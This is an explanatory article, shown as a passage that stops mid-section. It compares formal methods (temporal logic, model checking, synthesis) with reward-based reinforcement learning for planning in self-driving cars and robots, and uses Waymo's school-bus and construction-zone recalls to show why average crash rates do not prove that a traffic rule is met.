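# Formal methods and reward maximisation in planning for self-driving cars and robots

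## Requirements, rewards and three kinds of guarantee

Engineers have two main ways of getting self-driving cars and mobile robots to choose their movements well. One uses formal methods, a branch of computer science that began with checking programs and digital circuits. The engineer writes down in a mathematical language what the machine must do, then either proves that it meets these requirements or builds it so that it must. The other is reward maximisation, which comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Both approaches lead to claims called "guarantees", but what is guaranteed varies considerably.

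### What a planner does

A typical self-driving car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which a perception system uses the sensor readings to work out where the car is, where the lanes run and what else is moving. The planner uses this information to decide where the car should go, and a control system keeps the car on the planned path using the brake, throttle and steering. A drone has the same parts, adapted for flight.

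The planner usually has three levels. A mission planner picks the route. A behavioural planner makes local decisions, such as whether to stay in lane or proceed through an intersection. A trajectory planner turns each decision into a path the vehicle can follow. In mathematical work, the planner is called a policy, a rule that assigns an action to whatever is known of the situation, sometimes including what has happened so far. A planner depends on perception for all its facts. If the cameras miss the lights on a bus, even a planner that never breaks a rule about those lights will drive past.

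### Requirements on a whole mission

Many of the things people want from a self-driving car or robot concern the whole trip or task. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of reaching the destination in at most ten minutes, using the left lane only for passing, and slowing down for a pedestrian until she reaches the pavement. No single action meets or breaks the ten-minute rule. A mission requirement is a condition on what must happen during a trip or task, what must never happen, and the order in which things must happen.

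Many robot missions share the same kinds of requirements. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 mission requirements in ordinary language from the robotics literature and sorted them into 22 patterns. They compared these patterns with 1,251 formulas from research papers and practitioners' tools, and could obtain 1,154 of the formulas from the patterns. One scenario they drew up with industrial partners, in which a robot checks a shop for intruders at night, needs only two patterns, one for continuous patrolling and one for reporting any intruder the robot finds.

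Missions described in ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean that the robot must visit the kitchen first. A specification removes this ambiguity by stating the requirement in a formal language, so that any given behaviour either meets it or does not.

### A model with labels

An engineer needs a model to judge a machine's behaviour before it acts, and the standard model for uncertain surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, including a starting state; a set of allowed actions in each state; and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state, with the probabilities adding up to one. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. The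 model also has labels, or atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the bus signals are on". A labelling function lists which of them are true in each state.

In this example, a school bus is stopped at the kerb with a car behind it. The state records whether the car is behind the bus, alongside it or ahead, and whether the stop signals are on. The two labels are *signals_on* and *pass*, and *pass* holds whenever the car is alongside. When the car is behind the bus, the planner can wait or overtake. For illustration, we assume that signals which are off come on during any one step with probability 0.02. Overtaking while they are off leads to "alongside, signals off" with probability 0.98 and to "alongside, signals on" with probability 0.02, and one step later the car is ahead of the bus.

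As the car moves from state to state, the labels form a sequence called a trace. A clean overtake gives the trace {} → {pass} → {} → …, where {} means no label holds.

### Two requirements in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on traces. Its formulas combine labels using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and operators for time. The central time operator is "until" (U). *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines p U q as holding at a position in the trace if q holds there or at some later position, and p holds at every position from there until just before q holds. "Eventually p", written F p, is then *true* U p, and "always p", written G p, is ¬F ¬p, which means that ¬p never happens. X p requires p to hold at the next position.

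The school-bus rule is then

G(signals_on → ¬pass)

An implication counts as true wherever its first half is false, so the rule bites only at positions where the signals are on. Consider the trace

{} → {signals_on} → {signals_on} → {} → {pass} → {} → {} → …

The signals are on at the second and third positions, and *pass* is absent from both. The car overtakes at the fifth, when the signals are off. The trace meets the rule. Now consider

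{} → {signals_on, pass} → {signals_on} → {} → …

Here the signals came on just as the car drew level. The second position breaks the rule, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation. Many traffic rules have this form, in which it must always be true that if a premise holds, a conclusion holds too. Mehdipour and colleagues report on a project that wrote German rules for dual carriageways entirely in this form. They also warn that in formal methods a "safety specification" is any formula requiring that some undesired thing never happen, so "always stay in lane" counts as one, although changing lanes is often safe.

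A car can obey the school-bus rule by staying parked, so avoidance rules usually come with a requirement to get something done. Recurring patterns of robot missions supply these requirements. The formulas below follow the catalogue of Menghi and colleagues, with invented places. In them, "hall" is a place where none of the relevant labels holds.

| Pattern | In words | Formula | A trace that breaks it |
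|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Go to A and to B at some time, in any order | F(A) ∧ F(B) | A → hall → hall → … |
| Patrol | Keep returning to A and to B | GF(A) ∧ GF(B) | A → B → A → A → A → … |
| Avoid | Never enter C | G(¬C) | A → C → A → … |
| Respond | After every alarm, go to the exit | G(alarm → F(exit)) | alarm → hall → hall → … |
| Stay until | Remain in A until the call comes | A U call | A → B → call → … |

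The order of the operators changes a formula's meaning. Tumova and colleagues want a robot to avoid a floor coated with epoxy, and their example has ¬G(epoxy). Read strictly, that formula is satisfied as long as the robot is off the epoxy at some moment. The formula that requires the robot to stay off the epoxy at all times is G(¬epoxy).

The same care applies to GF, which stacks "always" on "eventually": from every point in the trace, however late, the event still lies ahead. A patrol mission that also rules out a third room reads

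GF(roomA) ∧ GF(roomB) ∧ G(¬roomC)

A robot that repeats {roomA} → {} → {roomB} → {} forever meets all three parts. A robot that goes to room A, then room B, then returns to room A and stays there forever fails the second part, even though it has visited both rooms. A robot that otherwise patrols correctly but passes through room C once fails the third part.

LTL formulas apply to endless traces, and no finite recording can settle whether a robot satisfies GF(roomB), which requires it to visit room B infinitely often. If the recording stops after an hour without a visit, the robot might still have gone there a minute later, and if it shows forty visits, the robot might never have gone there again. An avoidance rule is easier to test because a single violation in a recording proves a breach.

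Algorithms can translate every LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels one position at a time and records how far the specification has been met. The bus rule needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". The patrol mission needs four. The automaton starts in "waiting for A", moves to "waiting for B" when it reads *roomA*, and to "round complete" when it reads *roomB*, after which it waits for A again. Reading *roomC* sends it to "failed", where it stays. The trace meets the mission exactly when the automaton keeps returning to "round complete" forever. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, draw a three-state automaton of this kind for an office robot that must keep visiting two rooms. The automaton also gives the planner a memory, because a robot in the hall cannot tell from its location which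 room is due next, but the automaton's state holds that information.

### Distances, deadlines and robustness

Yes-or-no labels work well for rooms and signals but poorly for distances and speeds, and plain LTL does not measure elapsed time. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities and adds time limits to the operators. In the notation that Mehdipour and colleagues use, a speed limit over a trip of T seconds becomes G[0,T](v < v_max). A patrol rule might require a visit to room B within every ten minutes of a shift, so that a test can determine whether the rule was met.

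STL also gives each behaviour a score, called robustness, for how strongly it meets or breaks the requirement. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines how to calculate it. A simple condition "v is at least ε" has robustness v − ε. The robustness is the smaller of the two scores for "and", the larger for "or", the minimum score over the time window for "always", and the maximum for "eventually".

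*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses the rule that the distance to another car must never drop below 2 metres. Over a two-second window that is G[0,2](d ≥ 2). Suppose that the car measures the distance every half second and gets 6.1, 4.0, 2.7, 3.2 and 5.0 metres. Subtracting 2 from each gives

ρ = min(4.1, 2.0, 0.7, 1.2, 3.0) = 0.7

The car kept the rule with 0.7 metres to spare. If the closest reading had been 1.6 metres, the robustness would have been −0.4 and the car would have broken the rule. Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stayed at 2.7 metres throughout would also get 0.7. Some researchers therefore prefer variants that average over time. The calculation also uses only the five readings, and the cars may have come closer between two of them. When a formula combines a distance rule with a speed rule, the minimum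 compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on how the engineer scales them.

### Reward, return and discount

Reinforcement learning starts from a different piece of writing. At each step the planner receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. The return is the sum of the rewards over the trip, and training looks for the planner whose return is highest on average. Usually each later reward counts for a little less. With a discount factor γ, a number below one, the return is

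r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite on an endless trip and sets how far ahead the planner effectively looks. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.24 per cent.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds reward terms for safety, goal completion, comfort and rule compliance. A plausible reward for one step of driving is a weighted sum:

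r = 0.9 × progress + 0.15 × comfort − 1.5 × collision

The weights come from *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper that combines planning with the prediction of other drivers. The scales here are invented. Progress and comfort run from 0 to 1, and collision is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. A smooth step at full progress earns 1.05, and the same step with a crash earns −0.45. With γ = 0.9, two good steps followed by a crash earn 1.05 + 0.945 − 0.36, or about 1.63, while standing still in perfect comfort for three steps earns only 0.41. But a collision commonly ends the trip, as it does in the simulator that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses to train and test driving planners, so a crash also loses the reward from all later steps. A car that drives on smoothly forever earns 1.05/(1 − 0.9), or 10.5, far more than the 1.63 earned by crashing on the third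 step.

Other designers put most of the weight on how the trip ends. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arrival adds 25 to the reward, leaving the road subtracts 15, and a collision subtracts 10 if it is with another vehicle or 15 if it is with a pedestrian or cyclist. The reward can also include traffic rules. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) includes a large penalty for moving near the stop line at a red light, alongside terms for progress, spacing, comfort and lane keeping. An engineer could treat the school bus in the same way and subtract some amount w whenever *signals_on* and *pass* are both true. The planner may then still pass the bus while its signals are on, depending on w and the other terms in the sum.

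The importance of the exact weights seems to vary. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one planner with ten reward weights, resampled for each episode, and could then make it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously just by setting the weights. In *Driving is a Game*, however, changing the weights had only a minor effect on benchmark scores, while removing a term, especially progress, noticeably hurt performance. The two results are compatible because a planner's driving style can change while its benchmark score stays about the same.

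### Three claims that share the name "guarantee"

The strongest guarantee is that the requirement holds in every behaviour of the model. Engineers can establish this through model checking or synthesis. Model checking starts with an existing system. An algorithm explores all possible executions of a model of that system and either confirms that the specification holds or returns a counterexample, which is a specific execution that violates it. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found model checking in 130 of the 181 papers it surveyed. Synthesis is for cases where there is no planner yet, and an algorithm computes one from the model and the specification. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as a controller under which every trajectory from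 a given set of initial states satisfies the specification formula.

In the bus model, a planner that always waits has this guarantee, and one that overtakes does not, because the signals may come on at the wrong moment. If the model is changed so that an amber light always comes on at least one step before the stop signals, a planner that overtakes only when all lights are off meets the rule in every behaviour. That proof is useful on a street only if real buses give a real car enough warning, and the car may need longer than one step to pass. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, writing that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". The guarantee requires no probabilities, but it assumes that the model includes every possible event that affects whether the rule is met, that the labels match the facts, and that the formula expresses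 what people wanted.

A weaker claim is that the requirement holds with at least a stated probability in the model. Once the planner is fixed, an MDP assigns a probability, called the satisfaction probability, to the set of all traces that meet the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) poses the problem of finding the planner that maximises it. In the original bus model, the satisfaction probability is 0.98 for the planner that overtakes once while the signals are off. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, compute planners that meet an LTL task with a desired high probability when the workspace, the robot's actions and the outcomes of its tasks are all uncertain, and they study how much effort that probability requires. This kind of guarantee suits missions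 in which certainty is impossible, for instance because wheels slip. It relies on the assumptions behind the stronger claim and also assumes that the model's probabilities are right. If signals near a school actually come on with probability 0.05 per step, the planner's true satisfaction probability is 0.95, but the calculation still gives 0.98.

The last kind of claim needs no model of the world. Testers run the vehicle on n trips, judge each one against the requirement, and count the failures. If the true failure rate per trip is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so 1,000 trips without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence means that when the true rate is above the limit, the test wrongly passes the vehicle at most one time in twenty.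 Small samples are weak evidence, since the planner that breaks the bus rule on 2 per cent of its overtakes would still complete fifty of them without a failure about 36 per cent of the time.

This statistical claim assumes that the test trips are independent draws from the conditions the vehicle will meet in service, that the software doesn't change afterwards, and that someone can tell from a finished trip whether the vehicle met the requirement. The last assumption rules out the endless patrol unless it has a deadline. The claim puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Deliberately searching for a failing case, which engineers call falsification, is a good way to find bugs, but a search that finds none yields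 no failure rate, because its cases aren't a random sample.

### The three positions

Advocates of formal methods hold that a safety-critical planner should come with a written specification and a proof that the planner meets it in an explicit model. Advocates of reward maximisation hold that a planner trained on a good reward handles more situations than one computed from formulas, and that testing can provide the evidence that it is safe. Researchers who combine the two approaches train a planner on rewards and use logic for the requirements that must hold. For example, they may add a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

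## Why a good average safety record does not show that a requirement is met

In all 50 US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis broke this rule many times in the school year that began in August 2025. Waymo also reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Both can be true, because an injury crash rate doesn't count the times a car illegally passes a bus without hurting anyone.

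### The recall of December 2025

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the federal investigation on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after press reports about one car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, drove across the front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left around it and continued past the extended stop arm.

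Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that similar incidents with stopped school buses had probably happened before, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Atlanta's schools had already recorded six since May. Austin's had recorded 19, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). In one of the Austin incidents, a student who had just walked in front of the car was allegedly still crossing the road. Austin's count reached 20 by 1 December. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, but a district spokesman told CBS News that the company refused.

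On 10 December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that release, but not before it, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

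Waymo deployed this release widely in mid-September. The first known violation came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers investigated the rising number of passes, found the cause in October and released a fix between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

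After engineers changed the prediction software, a feature that relied on it began to behave differently around school buses. The miles the fleet drove before the 20 August release were therefore poor evidence of how it would behave around buses afterwards. That release may not explain every case, since Atlanta's count starts in May.

Waymo does not say in the filing whether its planner follows written rules, minimises a cost function or runs a learned policy. Any of the three could have produced the behaviour it describes, in which one aim wrongly took priority over another. Someone may have ranked two rules in the wrong order, given a term in the cost function too little weight, or trained a policy on too few examples of stopped buses. The recall is therefore not evidence against any one of these designs in particular.

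### Violations after the correction

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating several later cases in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

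In this account, the car stopped correctly and then continued because a false answer in effect gave the label *signals_on* the wrong value. It was not moving to clear the way for anyone. The same requirement had failed in a different way, and testing the November correction alone would not have revealed this failure.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating the cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

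NHTSA's finding does not prove that the correction failed. The cars drove with the August fault for about two months and with the corrected software for much longer, so even a much lower rate of violations could have produced the larger share of the incidents. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that acts on the evidence, and schools close for much of the summer. Both sides would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. NHTSA had asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle in December 2025.

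### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo issued further recalls in 2026 over other requirements. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April an empty car had detected possibly impassable water and driven on at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, it restricted where and when its cars drive if such flooding is likely.

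The next recall concerned closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 2 July, describes 13 cases from April and May in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In the seven Californian cases, cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. All the cars had new software by 29 June.

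Between 1 October and 9 November, however, Waymo's cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents, none of which led to a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One was again for closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a car that had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

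### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
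| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |

Waymo computed these figures itself, but it used crash reports that NHTSA requires and publishes, so other researchers can repeat the work. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger-car crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the "any injury" row, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It did not correct the other rows, which probably makes human drivers look better there than they are. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault and acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

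The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, partly because of the small sample there.

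So we have good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, at least on city streets. It shows very little about whether they stop for school buses, because the fleet could have passed every stopped bus it met without changing any crash rate in the table, as long as it caused no collision.

The distance driven also overstates the evidence, because the rule G(signals_on → ¬pass) can fail only when a bus with active signals is present. There was no such bus on nearly all of the 271.3 million miles, so the cars met the rule there however they drove. The insurance institute's data also end in 2024, before the August 2025 release, and Waymo's benchmark does not cover the freeways where cars entered closed lanes.

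### The argument from total harm

When CBS News asked Waymo about the federal investigation into school buses, the company pointed to its overall record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. This can be a serious argument, because if safety rules exist to prevent injuries, a fleet that prevents many injuries should stay on the road even if it sometimes breaks a rule without hurting anyone.

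By Waymo's figures, its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had, or about one fewer for every five million miles. At two million miles a week, taking the fleet off the road for two and a half weeks would lead to about one extra serious crash and 15 extra injury crashes, assuming that average human drivers drove the same miles instead. The bus violations that Waymo traced to the August release had caused no collisions.

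Human drivers also pass stopped buses. In the January incident in Austin, the NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed its November software handled stopped buses better than human drivers. If he was right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would also reduce illegal passes.

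The argument is a good case against banning a fleet for every broken rule, but a weaker reason for not worrying about the rule. Peña's claim is about violations per encounter, which a crash rate cannot support, and KSAT's report gives no figures for either the cars or human drivers. On 2 December 2025 Waymo's Safety Board reviewed information that included how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and still decided on a recall.

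A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a lapse by one driver who ignores a stop arm. The August release went to all of Waymo's fleet, and the company said in its recall filing that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A single update can make a dangerous action more common in several cities at once, and the crash record may not change until a car hits someone.

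Total harm also does not show who bears the risk. Passengers and other drivers gain most of the benefit in the table, while children at bus stops bear the risk when a car passes a bus. A parent could reasonably accept that the fleet reduces injuries overall and still want it to stop for buses. Waymo could reduce injuries and also stop for buses, because it corrected the August fault within weeks while its service continued.

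Regulators also examine a car's conduct separately from the fleet's average record. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing what the company said were minor injuries, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. A low rate of pedestrian injuries across the fleet would not show whether it had been.

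### How many stopped buses would be enough

Tests can provide evidence about the bus rule if they count encounters with stopped buses instead of trips. If the cars never break the rule in n independent encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. Waymo would therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that its cars break the rule less than once in 10,000 encounters.

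Violations raise the number. The table uses the same 95 per cent confidence and fixes the number of encounters in advance.

| Violations observed | Upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A planner that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one violation in 20,000 encounters, half the rate the target allows, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent. To pass reliably, a company needs either a much better planner than the target requires or a much longer test.

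The software must also stay the same throughout. About seven weeks passed between the wide deployment of the August release and the first corrected cars. To collect 30,000 encounters in that time, each of the 3,067 cars would have had to meet about ten stopped buses. A city fleet may well manage this, but the next release would restart the count unless engineers could show that it left the relevant behaviour unchanged. The prediction update shows how hard that is. Finding a fault takes far less data, and Waymo's engineers traced this one within weeks of the first known violation.

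The encounters also need to be independent of each other. A thousand encounters with the same bus on the same straight road provide less information than a thousand different ones, and may never include a car coming out of a side street in front of the bus. Tests with real buses also put children at risk. Companies can use simulations and closed tracks instead, but they must then show that the results also hold on the street.

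The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. It uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

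Waymo has now driven almost that distance, but this does not amount to the test that Kalra and Paddock described, because the total combines many versions of the software and Waymo's headline figures group deaths with serious injuries. Its 95 per cent reduction in crashes causing death or serious injury corresponds to about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. A large fleet can now cover the distance, which looked like the main obstacle ten years ago, but checking a rule about a rare situation still requires a count of how often that situation occurred.

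### What regulators and standards ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards, the agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. It does not approve automated driving systems before they go on the road. The federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Waymo cited none of them in the school-bus filing, so the recall is for a safety defect, not a breach of a standard.

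Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without causing a reportable crash. This helps explain why the agency learned of the Atlanta incident from the press. IIHS also concluded that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

NHTSA can ask for much more once it has opened an investigation. In a December 2025 letter, it asked Waymo when a car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, what tests the company had run, and how the software had reached each decision that led to a possible violation. It did not ask for a proof that the planner meets the rule. If a company does not answer fully, NHTSA can impose penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

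Other regulators and standards bodies rely more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For example, the claim that a car is safe in Austin may depend on a narrower claim that it does not pass stopped school buses. That claim needs evidence that the car recognises the signals, that the planner responds correctly, and that remote assistants give correct answers. If an incident undermines one of these claims, the company has to fix the argument as well as the software. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready.

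The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems takes this approach. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, submit vehicles to track and road tests, and monitor and report on vehicles in service.

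Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates safety from obedience to traffic law. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must drive to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A low crash rate would not satisfy the second condition. The Act treats rule-keeping as a matter of probability but sets no numerical limit on the risk. The government has said it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

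Two technical standards cover how engineers gather the evidence. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design or the sensors fall short in some situation, as in the school-bus fault. It requires engineers to identify hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, sets out what a safety case should address but does not prescribe a type of planner or a maximum crash rate.

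None of these laws and standards requires a formal proof. ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification as one of several methods for software at its two highest safety levels. A company can also use a proof as evidence in a safety case. For the bus rule, it could prove that the planner never passes a bus when the label *signals_on* is true. The company would need other evidence that a remote assistant will not answer "No" when the signals are on.

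## Building a planner from a logical specification

A company that wants to prove its planner never passes a stopped school bus can write the planner and then check it, or compute the planner from the rule. Supporters of formal methods like the second approach because the planner is "correct by construction", meaning the calculation that produces it also proves that it meets the rule in the model.

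### The case for writing the requirement first

On this view, engineers should specify what the machine must do before deciding how it will do it. If no planner can meet the requirement in the model, the synthesis algorithm reports this, so the engineers find out before deploying the machine. Manganaris and colleagues add that logic can define long, many-part tasks more concisely than a reward function or a set of demonstrations can.

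Supporters also distrust testing, because many faults appear only when components that work well separately are put together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car with three such components: a trajectory planner that generated the path, a safety system that braked hard if the car strayed from the path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the steering could not follow the path and the car headed for the barrier. The safety system slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unlucky choice of parameters for the planned paths, which a test would reveal only on a turn of that kind.

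Planners written by hand also become hard to understand. A simple behavioural planner may start as a state machine with fewer than five states. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, after engineers patch the odd cases found in testing, it may become at least three interacting machines with more than 20 states each. These have over 8,000 combinations of states, too many for anyone to check by reading.

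Model checking found a fault of this sort in Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition. The organisers could send each car commands to pause, run or shut down. Engineers modelled Alice's driving software in a model checker named Spin and wrote seven requirements in LTL, including that a pause command must eventually lead to the paused state. An early version failed the pause requirement because it checked for commands only at the start of each processing cycle and read only the latest one. If "pause" arrived mid-cycle and "run" came straight after it, the car never stopped. A tester would have found this fault only by happening to send the commands with that timing. The engineers changed the software to store all commands in a queue and process them one by one.

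Most supporters of formal methods do not claim that proofs make testing unnecessary. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends combining formal methods with other robust engineering techniques. He would use explicit rules for high-level decisions, so that engineers can inspect them, and keep neural networks for jobs such as recognising objects. He regards the difference between the model and the real world as arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. But he also cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Because that study used simulation rather than proof, it suggests only that a rough model can reproduce most of the faults that matter.

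### Computing a patrol plan

The patrol mission GF(roomA) ∧ GF(roomB) ∧ G(¬roomC) shows how synthesis works. Suppose rooms A, B and C all open onto one hall, where the robot starts.

The engineer first turns the floor into a finite model. The robot's position varies continuously, so the engineer divides the floor into regions, here the three rooms and the hall. Each region must have one fixed set of labels, so no region can lie partly inside room C. The engineer then lists the possible moves. The robot can stay where it is or go between the hall and any room. The move from the hall to room B belongs in the model only if the motion controller can drive the robot there from any point in the hall without entering room C. For now, every move succeeds.

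Next, an algorithm translates the formula into the four-state automaton described earlier, whose states are "waiting for A", "waiting for B", "round complete" and "failed".

The algorithm then combines the floor model and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product pairs a region with an automaton state. Each step moves the robot on the floor and updates the automaton according to the labels of the region the robot enters. From (hall, waiting for A), a move to room A leads to (room A, waiting for B). A move to room B leads to (room B, waiting for A), because a visit to B does not count until the robot has been to A. The product has 4 × 4 = 16 states, and the robot can reach nine of them from its starting point. Four of those nine contain "failed", and once the robot enters one of them, it can never return to the other five.

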